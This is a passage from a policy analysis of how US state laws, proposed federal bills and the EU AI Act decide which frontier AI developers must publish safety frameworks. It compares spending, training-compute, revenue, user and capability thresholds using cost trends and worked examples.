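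Epoch AI gives no interval for its estimate that costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, but its other figures allow a rough check. Training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about five a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. Chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Dividing compute growth by growth in performance per dollar gives annual cost growth of about 3.4 times, or 2.7 to 4.0 across the interval.

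In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds a slower rise. The cost of the most expensive known training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in March 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, which is only about a doubling each year. However, the largest run in Epoch AI's records is Grok 4, from July 2025. If it is also the most expensive, the tenfold rise took 28 months, a rate of about 2.7 times a year. Later runs may be missing because their developers haven't disclosed enough to estimate them.

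Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. With the chips in the earlier examples, that is about 139 million chip-hours, or $278 million at $2 per chip-hour. Three final runs of this size would cost less than $1 billion. But experiments and salaries usually cost much more than the final run, so any company that trains at this scale has almost certainly spent more than $1 billion over 36 months.

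### Spending and results at nine developers

OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts described in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to a chart by R&D World.

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, belong to larger companies, so outsiders must estimate their spending from their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that DeepMind had computing equivalent to 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Renting a million of them at $2 an hour each would cost $17.5 billion a year. Epoch AI is less sure about Meta and thinks SpaceXAI was probably fifth among the leading laboratories. But renting 20,000 chips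 at that price for three years would be enough to reach the $1 billion threshold, so the uncertainty does not affect whether these three are above it.

Anthropic's prospectus shows how far off such estimates can be. Epoch AI had estimated that the company spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute, according to Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026). Epoch AI explains that it based the estimate on press reports of Anthropic's own projections. Reuters reported that the prospectus gave $12.65 billion for operating expenses and $7.33 billion for compute. The estimate was therefore about 23 percent too low for the total and 7 percent too low for compute. An error of 23 percent would not change the classification of a company that spends ten times the threshold, but it could easily misclassify one that spends $900 million.

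The last column of the table is a broad placing for late 2026, not a benchmark score.

| Developer | AI spending | Type of figure | Over $1 billion? | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $27.0 billion on research and development, 2024–2025 | Audited for 2025, reported for 2024 | Yes | At the frontier |
| Anthropic | $9.74 billion on research and development, first half of 2026 | Reported | Yes | At the frontier |
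| Google DeepMind | At least $17.5 billion a year at rental prices | Estimated | Yes | At the frontier |
| Meta | No separate total, but one of the five largest laboratories by computing | Estimated | Yes | Behind the frontier |
| SpaceXAI | No separate total, but one of the five largest laboratories by computing | Estimated | Yes | Behind the frontier |
| Zhipu | About $830 million on research, 2023–2025 | Audited | Not by the end of 2025 | Behind the frontier, open weights |
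| MiniMax | $509 million on research, 2023–2025 | Audited | No | Behind the frontier, open weights |
| DeepSeek | No published total | None | Unknown | Behind the frontier, open weights |
| Safe Superintelligence | No published total | None | Unknown | None released |

The three developers at the frontier have each spent many times $1 billion, but among the largest spenders, the amount spent does not reliably show who has the better model. Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025, including the cost of serving its customers, were about two thirds of OpenAI's research and development spending alone, yet both companies are at the frontier. Meta had one of the largest stocks of computing power in 2025, but its Llama 4 models, released that April, trailed the leading American and Chinese ones.

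Differences in compute prices also weaken the link between spending and capability, because a developer that pays more for the same chip-hours spends more without getting a better model. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and according to Sacra, the company blamed its lower profit margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing bought at higher prices.

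Capability also depends on the methods a developer uses. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score. Frontier scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. Two developers with equal budgets could therefore have progressed at very different rates, depending on how soon they adopted reasoning.

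### Who is wrongly covered, and who is missed?

A threshold produces a false positive when it covers a company whose models could not cause a catastrophe, and a false negative when it misses a company whose models could cause one. Meta is above the threshold, and being behind the frontier doesn't make it a false positive. A model that trails the best by a year may still be dangerous, and a company with that much computing power could catch up quickly.

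Companies outside the table are better candidates for false positives. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing probably happens outside frontier labs. Many companies may therefore spend over $1 billion on AI without working on frontier models. The FRONTIER Act's operations threshold and Ball's narrower definition of research would exclude most of them. The remaining false positives under Ball's draft are companies that spend $1 billion on general-purpose models and fail. They would have to write a framework they didn't need, but this would cost little compared with the money they had already lost.

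The false negatives are more worrying. At the end of 2025, Zhipu and MiniMax were both below $1 billion in recorded research expense, and DeepSeek may have been too. All three release model weights, which makes a dangerous capability harder to contain. A developer is a false negative only if one of its models could help cause a catastrophe, which can't be determined from spending figures. If one of these developers has such a model, neither federal text would require it to have published a framework.

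Zhipu may have crossed the threshold since then. If it kept spending at its 2025 rate, its 36-month total reached $1 billion around June 2026. Anthropic, too, could well have been below a $1 billion threshold for much of 2023, when its Claude models were already among the best available. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its compute spending that year at $433 million, though salaries and spending from earlier years would add to its total.

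Safe Superintelligence is hard to classify at all, because it has published neither a model nor its accounts.

The nine developers include no clear false positives and two to four possible false negatives. The lack of false positives partly reflects which companies are on the list, since a company that spent $1 billion on a mediocre model and gave up would attract little attention. Still, the results suggest that, for well-known developers, a $1 billion threshold is more likely to be too high than too low.

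### How a fixed threshold drifts

The cost of building a given capability keeps falling, while a threshold written into law stays the same. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

cost = starting cost ÷ r^t

The time it takes to fall from the starting cost to some lower cost is:

t = ln(starting cost ÷ lower cost) ÷ ln(r)

If the cost of developing a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that now costs $1 billion to develop will cost $100 million in about 2.1 years. If the cost falls sixfold a year, it will reach $100 million in about 1.3 years.

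Considering better algorithms and cheaper chips separately helps in choosing a realistic value for r. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Multiplying this by Epoch AI's factor of 1.49 for cheaper chips implies that the cost falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year, with a range of roughly 2.7 to 7.9.

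| Yearly fall in cost | Time until a $1 billion capability costs $100 million | Its cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | 2.3 years | $51 million |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | $37 million |
| 4.2 times | 1.6 years | $13 million |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | $5 million |
| 7.9 times | 1.1 years | $2 million |

These figures are rough estimates. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, using data that predates o1, so their results may leave out much recent progress. On the other hand, salaries do not fall with the price of chips, so the cost of a whole research programme probably falls more slowly than the cost of its computing. The last column is the least reliable because it depends on the trend holding for three years.

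The lag between closed and open-weight models is another indication of how long an expensive capability stays expensive. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. A year later, using its capabilities index, it estimated the lag at about three months. The two estimates use different methods, which may account for part of the drop.

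Falling costs alone cannot explain how followers keep up so cheaply. OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024 and 2025 was about 36 times Zhipu's research expense. If costs fall 4.2 times a year, a 36-fold saving takes about two and a half years, but the best open-weight models are much closer behind than that. OpenAI also pays for products and experiments that Zhipu doesn't attempt. Much of a leader's budget goes on finding out what works, and followers don't have to pay for that again because they can learn from published research and distil other developers' models.

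Rising budgets have the opposite effect, because they push more companies over a fixed threshold. If a developer spends $100 million in its first year and triples its spending each year, its total spending reaches $1 billion about eight months into its third year. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose 329 percent from a year earlier.

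Thresholds based on training operations cover more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used public data about notable models to produce a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the yearly increase growing. Epoch AI's similar projections use investment in the largest training run as one of three inputs, so their counts depend heavily on whether budgets keep growing.

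Rising budgets and falling costs affect different companies, so their effects don't cancel out. Rising budgets push more large developers over the threshold, which raises the cost of compliance and supervision. Falling costs let developers below the threshold build more capable models. If an official raises the threshold to $3 billion to address the first problem, the second gets worse. The FRONTIER Act allows officials to raise the threshold but not to lower it.

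### Hooker's case against compute as a measure of risk

Most of the research on the second link, from capability to risk, concerns training compute. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain, and changing so fast, that fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Hooker led a research group at Cohere, which develops comparatively small models and made the same case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. Cohere has a commercial interest in how legislators see the issue, but that is no reason to dismiss her evidence.

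Hooker points out that small models can beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, distillation and better training after the first stage, which add little to the count of operations.

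Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the difference, however. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, and Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon 180B. Falcon therefore took about five times as much compute, although it has over 20 times as many parameters. Llama-3 8B is still a clear case of a model doing better with less compute.

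Hooker's second argument is that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Scaling laws describe a regular relationship between training compute and a model's error in predicting text, but regulators want to know other things, such as when a model will be able to help with a biological weapon. Some abilities, including writing code, have improved fairly predictably over a wide range of compute, while others have improved erratically. Each data point requires training an expensive model, so researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 data points. She points out that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations instead of some other number.

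She also notes that risk depends on much more than the size of the training run. If two developers use the same number of operations but only one trains its model to refuse harmful requests, the two models pose different risks. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, she warns that a system of several modest models can be more dangerous than any of them alone.

### Heim and Koessler's reply

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". Compute is related to a model's prediction error, which is related to its capabilities, which are related to risk, but each of these relationships is imperfect. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse AI, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society can cope with an attack.

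Each imperfect link added to such a chain weakens the correlation between its two ends. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three relationships has a correlation of 0.8, and that nothing else connects compute to risk. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. If spending also has a correlation of 0.8 with compute, and is related to risk only through compute, its correlation with risk is about 0.41.

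Heim and Koessler reach a different conclusion from Hooker's. They would use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to decide which models a company and its regulator should examine, and then use evaluations to determine which safeguards a model needs. They recommend basing light or reversible duties on crude measures and reserving burdensome ones for measures that track the actual risk more closely. The EU AI Act works roughly this way. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can show that it doesn't.

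A spending threshold can work as a filter if it includes most of the dangerous models and leaves out most of the rest, even if spending doesn't rank models accurately. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly argues that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. New dangers would then appear first in models above the threshold.

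Both defences predate the wide use of reasoning models. Heim and Koessler expected that improvements made after pretraining would not let a model skip several generations of scaling, and they recommended counting only pretraining compute. The success of o1-mini weakens that advice. It does not weaken the general idea of a first filter, because a regulator can count more of the training or use a different measure.

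### Does the reply work for money?

Some of Hooker's objections apply less to a company's total spending than to training compute. Cleaner data, better training methods and distillation add little training compute, but they require researchers, experiments and a good teacher model, which cost money. Two of her examples, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 27B, were cheap to train, but they came from Meta and Google, whose total spending would have been far above $1 billion. Two others, Command R and Aya, came from Cohere, a much smaller company, so measuring total spending addresses only some of these cases.

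Her complaint about unexplained numbers also applies to dollar thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan called their $1 billion figure illustrative, and no published evidence shows that danger begins at that amount. Spending is an even weaker indicator than computing operations of whether a developer has made its model safe, since safety work can itself add to the total.

Heim and Koessler's reasons for using compute apply only partly to spending. They favor compute because developers can estimate it before training, cloud companies can confirm it without learning how a model works, and reducing it usually weakens the model. But a test of past spending doesn't count the run a developer is about to start, and a developer can lower its total by reallocating shared costs without weakening its model.

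As chips get cheaper, a company can do more computing before it reaches a spending threshold. The same is true of SB 1047's cost test, but not of a threshold set in operations. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, assuming a deliberately low rental price for chips. If performance per dollar grows by 49 percent a year, the same run would cost about $21 million three years later.

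The first-filter argument justifies false positives better than false negatives. Later evaluations can show that a harmless company's models are safe if the threshold covers it, but nobody is required to run the evaluations that would reveal a dangerous company the threshold missed. A law that relies on a first filter should therefore set it low and keep the duties it triggers light. A $1 billion threshold that can only rise is hard to reconcile with that approach.

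The argument still supports a spending threshold for one purpose, finding new dangers early. If large spenders usually reach a dangerous capability first, they can evaluate it and warn everyone else before smaller developers catch up. Heim and Koessler point out that society may adapt in the meantime, for example by using AI to find and repair software flaws, so a capability may be less dangerous by the time it is cheap to develop. If smaller developers take a year to catch up, that might be long enough to fix the most important software, but three months probably wouldn't be.

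Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones that adjust automatically, covering perhaps the top 5 to 10 percent of models on an index of several measures. The European Union similarly sets its threshold for risk of poverty at 60 percent of median income, so the threshold moves as incomes change.

A spending threshold could likewise be a fixed share of what the largest developer spends. If OpenAI's $27.0 billion were the highest total, a threshold of 2 percent would be $540 million, which would cover Zhipu but narrowly exclude MiniMax. If the highest total tripled, the threshold would rise to $1.62 billion and exempt Zhipu unless it had doubled its spending. A relative threshold would keep the number of covered companies manageable, but it would rise even as dangerous capabilities became cheaper. Hooker's index would avoid some of this problem by measuring more than inputs.

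### Distillation, computing at the time of use, and biology

A spending threshold is weakest when someone can obtain a dangerous capability without paying for the research behind it. The most familiar way to do this is distillation. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that a student model can be nearly as capable as its teacher while taking fewer than 10^25 operations to train. Fenwick adds that this may not exempt a developer from the EU AI Act, because European officials can also classify a model by its performance on benchmarks. The federal spending tests have no alternative way to cover an outsider with a small budget.

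Fine-tuning can be cheaper still. It typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 1 percent of the computing for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $700,000. Someone could spend that amount, less than a thousandth of the $1 billion threshold, on removing the safeguards from an open-weight model.

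Users' spending on inference compute also falls outside the threshold. Hooker cites estimates that techniques applied after training, such as generating many answers and choosing the best, can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A person who downloads an open-weight model and spends $5 million running it on one difficult problem is using a model, not developing one, so the money wouldn't count under either federal text. Giving a model specialised documents along with the question requires no further training and may cost even less.

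Heim and Koessler suggest allowing for future improvements of this kind by setting an operations threshold about ten times lower than current models alone would justify. Legislators could apply the same margin to spending, lowering a $1 billion threshold to $100 million. That would cover MiniMax and probably many similar companies, along with a larger number of start-ups that pose no serious risk.

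No such margin would be enough for specialised biological models. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for tasks such as predicting protein structure generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do. The quality of their data matters more, and researchers have not established that these tools improve predictably with compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At $70 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 10^23 costs about $70,000.

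By mid-2024, the biological model xTrimoPGLM had exceeded the lower threshold sixfold, using about $420,000 of computing at the same price. Hooker says that it and other models near the threshold did not appear to differ in risk from earlier ones, so 10^23 may have been too low. She also found that a developer could easily avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data just below half of the training material, since the much higher general threshold would then apply.

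A $1 billion spending threshold would have to be lowered by a factor of about 2,400 to cover a model that cost $420,000. Even then, it wouldn't distinguish a model that designs medicines from one that designs viruses.

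## How does spending compare with other tests?

Instead of measuring spending, a legislature can decide which frontier developers need safety frameworks by training operations, revenue, number of users or the capabilities a model shows in tests. It can also let a regulator designate models one at a time. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws, all settled on operations and revenue, and none now has a spending threshold.

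### What each test measures

SB 53 lists useful criteria for comparing these tests. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. In doing so, it must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how complicated that is to work out, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify the answer.

| Test | What it measures | When the developer knows | Who can verify it |
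|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Computing used to build one model | Roughly, before training | The developer and, in part, its cloud company |
| AI spending | Resources put into AI work | As it spends, or from its budget if planned spending counts | The developer, or an accountant hired to examine that figure |
| Revenue | Size of the whole business | At the end of the year | The company's ordinary auditor |
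| Monthly users | How many people a product reaches | After release | Mainly the developer |
| Demonstrated capability | What one model can do | After at least some training | Anyone with access to the model and an agreed test |
| Designation | Whatever the regulator considers | When the regulator decides | The regulator, and a court if the developer appeals |

Revenue is the easiest of these tests to work out and verify. A company's total revenue is a line in its accounts, and nobody has to decide which part relates to AI. But revenue has the weakest connection to danger, since a company can earn billions from groceries and nothing from a model it hasn't released. Spending on AI is more closely connected to danger but harder to verify.

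The number of users shows how many people a faulty product could harm at once, but users are hard to count when they access the model through another company's app.

A capability test comes closest to measuring what the law is meant to address. However, evaluators have no agreed methods for measuring even cyber or weapons capability, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on an OpenAI proposal of the same name. Two competent testers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

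### How California came to use revenue

In early July 2025, SB 53 covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The bill's author then agreed to exempt developers with annual revenue of $100 million or less. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, says this was meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups and cites the transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier.

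Anthropic had suggested covering developers with either about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. California's amendment kept the revenue figure but left out the spending alternative. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales would therefore have met Anthropic's threshold for companies but not California's.

The committee also presented the revenue test as a response to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which had called training compute an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate. This reasoning is weak because adding a second condition could only remove companies from the bill, and it did nothing about dangerous models trained with fewer operations. Protecting start-ups is a better reason, but it applies to few companies. The bill's author told the committee that developers at this scale were spending hundreds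 of millions of dollars on training, which an ordinary start-up can't afford.

The revenue threshold rose to $500 million in September. In a second analysis with the same title, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list includes no calculation to support the new threshold.

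The same amendments divided the law into two tiers, so the change in coverage was more complicated than a fivefold increase. For a developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the duties changed as follows.

| Annual revenue | After the July amendments | In the September version |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million or less | None | Basic duties |
| Over $100 million, up to $500 million | All duties | Basic duties |
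| Over $500 million | All duties | All duties |

More developers therefore had some duties, but fewer had to write a framework. The basic duties include reporting critical safety incidents, protecting whistleblowers and publishing a short report on each new model. The report covers matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but doesn't have to include a risk assessment.

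Revenue for the previous calendar year determines the tier, so a developer that earns $700 million in 2026 is a large frontier developer throughout 2027. This rule is easy to apply. But if a developer released its first product in February 2027 and earned $2 billion by December, California wouldn't require a framework until January 2028, 11 months after the release.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine which developers it covered. Adding developers that were poorly funded or well behind the frontier would still have required a new law, however dangerous they seemed. The final version lets the Department of Technology only make recommendations, with the first due by January 1, 2027.

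Those recommendations could still bring back a spending test. The department's task is to make the upper tier apply to "well-resourced" frontier developers, and a laboratory with $3 billion from investors is well resourced even if it has no revenue. The department must also follow any definition in federal law that fits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, California would have reason to consider that bill's combination of revenue and spending.

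### New York and Illinois

The amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a large frontier developer in the same words as California. The definition doesn't explain the $500 million figure, but the likely reason is consistency with California. New York's definition of an affiliate covers control both directly and through intermediaries, so it avoids the gap in the FRONTIER Act's wording.

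The amended act covers a different group of companies from the version that first passed. A developer that has spent $3 billion and earned nothing no longer needs a safety protocol, while a small AI unit in a very large group may need a framework because of its parent's revenue. The amended act also drops the separate test for distilled models. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so one that cheaply fine-tunes or distils another company's model probably has no duties in either tier.

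New York also makes its large frontier developers pay for the state office that administers the act. A higher revenue threshold leaves fewer companies to share that cost.

Illinois uses the same two thresholds but imposes heavier duties under SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From January 2028, large frontier developers must publish a framework and have an independent auditor check each year whether they follow it. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit duty begins.

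Heim and Koessler recommended imposing burdensome duties only when the test for them tracks risk closely. By that standard, Illinois had more reason than California to ask whether revenue identifies the right companies. Because all three states use the same figure, though, a developer only has to work out its status once.

### The European Union's power to designate

Besides its presumption about models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act lets officials designate models below that number as posing systemic risk. A passage of the California report quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists what they may consider:

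- the number of parameters and the size of the dataset;
- the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training;
- results on benchmarks and other tests of capability;
- the model's reach, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users.

A scientific panel can also alert officials to a model that the numerical thresholds miss.

Training cost is one of several pieces of evidence, with no fixed dollar figure. In the three American states, by contrast, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not covered by the law, regardless of its test results, unless the legislature changes the definition.

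Designation makes the law less predictable, because a developer below the threshold can't be sure that officials won't designate its model. Officials may also act too late, because benchmark results often become public only when a developer releases a model, and if the developer also releases the weights, nobody can recall them. A numerical threshold is still useful for finding the largest models early, and designation can add models that the threshold misses.

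Giving officials more discretion also gives companies more reason to lobby them. Khan warns that a body that revises its own standards is open to influence from the companies with the most technical expertise. She recommends that it consult the public and give reasons when it changes binding rules. A regulator could follow the same procedure before designating a model, although consultation would add to the delay.

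### Requiring both tests or accepting either

The way a law combines two tests can matter as much as the thresholds. Suppose 20 developers pass an operations test, 12 pass a revenue test, and 8 of these pass both. A law that requires both tests covers 8 developers, while one that accepts either covers 24 (20 + 12 − 8).

The choice also affects the kinds of mistake that occur under a law. Suppose that each test alone misses 20 percent of dangerous developers and wrongly covers 10 percent of harmless ones, and that the mistakes are unrelated.

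| Rule | Dangerous developers missed | Harmless developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20% | 10% |
| Both tests required | 36% | 1% |
| Either test enough | 4% | 19% |

If the law applies only to developers that meet both tests, it covers 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, of the dangerous developers. If meeting either test is enough, it misses those that meet neither, which is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent.

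The mistakes are often related. A developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply is likely to be below both an operations threshold and a spending threshold, so covering developers that cross either one would help less than the table suggests. Revenue and spending thresholds complement each other better, since each can cover developers that the other misses.

This is a good argument for Anthropic's 2026 proposal, which accepts either one from a developer that passes its operations test, and against requiring both, as the FRONTIER Act does.

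### What researchers, companies and advocates recommend

Bommasani and colleagues advised against relying on one threshold for every purpose, because policies differ in how early a result is needed and how easily outsiders must be able to verify it. They recommended that legislators, if they use training compute at all, use it to decide which developers deserve a closer look. They preferred it to dataset size or monetary cost, which they called "difficult to calibrate across different developers". The four totals calculated earlier for one cluster of chips support their objection to cost, at least for developers near a threshold.

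Since 2025, Anthropic has raised the figure in its revenue test from about $100 million to $500 million, adjusted for inflation, and limited the test to revenue derived from AI. The narrower definition brings back the allocation problem, because a search company would have to decide how much of its advertising income came from AI-generated answers. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

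Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the same thresholds for rules that go well beyond transparency. He wants the government to have legal authority to block or deter the release of a model that poses catastrophic risks. The thresholds would only identify the developers that had to test their models, and the government would need evidence about the model itself before it could act. This role for the thresholds is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommended.

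OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes no figure for operations, revenue or spending. It treats the three state laws as a foundation for a federal one, which suggests that OpenAI could accept their thresholds. It would base some further duties on capability. Developers above "specified capability thresholds" would undergo regular outside assessments, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test the most capable models before release.

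OpenAI doesn't specify those capability thresholds. It promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups, but Khan objects that keeping this promise depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for compliance. Without that information, legislators can't tell whether the proposal would protect small companies or established ones.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, relies more directly on spending. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. It has no revenue test, so a developer without sales would not be exempt.

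ARI's dollar threshold could still exempt some developers of frontier models. With the chips in the earlier examples, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 27.8 million chip-hours and costs about $56 million at $2 per chip-hour. A developer could train one such model every year and remain exempt if it spent less than $44 million a year on other training. Cheaper computing would make this exemption larger. ARI wants the regulator to review the operations threshold on a fixed schedule, but it doesn't mention a similar review of the dollar threshold in its description of who would be covered.

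ARI also mentions a federal blueprint from Google, without describing its thresholds.

ARI and Anthropic expect that capability may eventually become part of the test, and California's Department of Technology can recommend adding it to the test in SB 53. None of the three has yet proposed a definition of capability that a developer could apply.

### Four developers under different rules

Four invented developers show how these choices work in practice. The laboratory has investors but no product. The group is a large retailer with a small AI unit. The distiller started three years ago and builds cheap models from the outputs of other companies' models. The leader sells one of the best general-purpose models.

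| | Laboratory | Group | Distiller | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations for largest model | 3 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Revenue, past year | None | $50 billion | $60 million | $20 billion |
| Revenue from AI, past year | None | $20 million | $60 million | $20 billion |
| AI spending, past 36 months | $2.4 billion | $200 million | $90 million | $15 billion |
| AI spending, past year | $1.2 billion | $100 million | $40 million | $8 billion |
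| Training costs, past year | $500 million | $80 million | $15 million | $3 billion |
| Monthly users | None | 2 million | 30 million | 400 million |

In the next table, "yes" means that the developer would have to meet the rule's main safety duties, which usually include publishing a framework. The exception is the user test, which triggers a different document in Ball's draft. The EU row assumes that each developer offers its model in Europe, which a lab with no product might not do for years.

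| Rule | Laboratory | Group | Distiller | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations, with no other test | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois | Basic duties only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ball's spending test | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier only | Lowest tier only | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's 2026 proposal | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| ARI's blueprint | Yes | No | No | Yes |
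| 25 million monthly users | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes, by presumption | Yes, by presumption | Only if designated | Yes, by presumption |

Every rule covers the leader, so the choice of test matters mainly for the other three. The state laws require a framework from the retail group, which has spent $200 million on AI, but not from the laboratory, which has spent 12 times as much. Ball's draft requires one from the laboratory but not the retail group. The FRONTIER Act requires one from neither, because the laboratory does not meet its revenue test and the retail group does not meet its spending test.

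However, exempting the group isn't clearly right. It has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and spending little on other research doesn't make that model less capable. Someone who treats spending as a sign of frontier work would exempt the group, while someone who trusts training compute as a first filter would want the group to test its model. Under ARI's blueprint, another $20 million of training in the same year would bring the group under the rules.

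The distiller meets only the threshold for users, and its 30 million users are not evidence that its model is dangerous. Even the original RAISE Act, which had a separate test for distilled models, would have exempted the distiller because it has spent less than $100 million in total. A capability test would cover the distiller if its model turned out to be dangerous, but none of the American rules in the table includes one. European officials could designate the model because of its benchmark results or its reach, but probably only after its release brought it to their attention.
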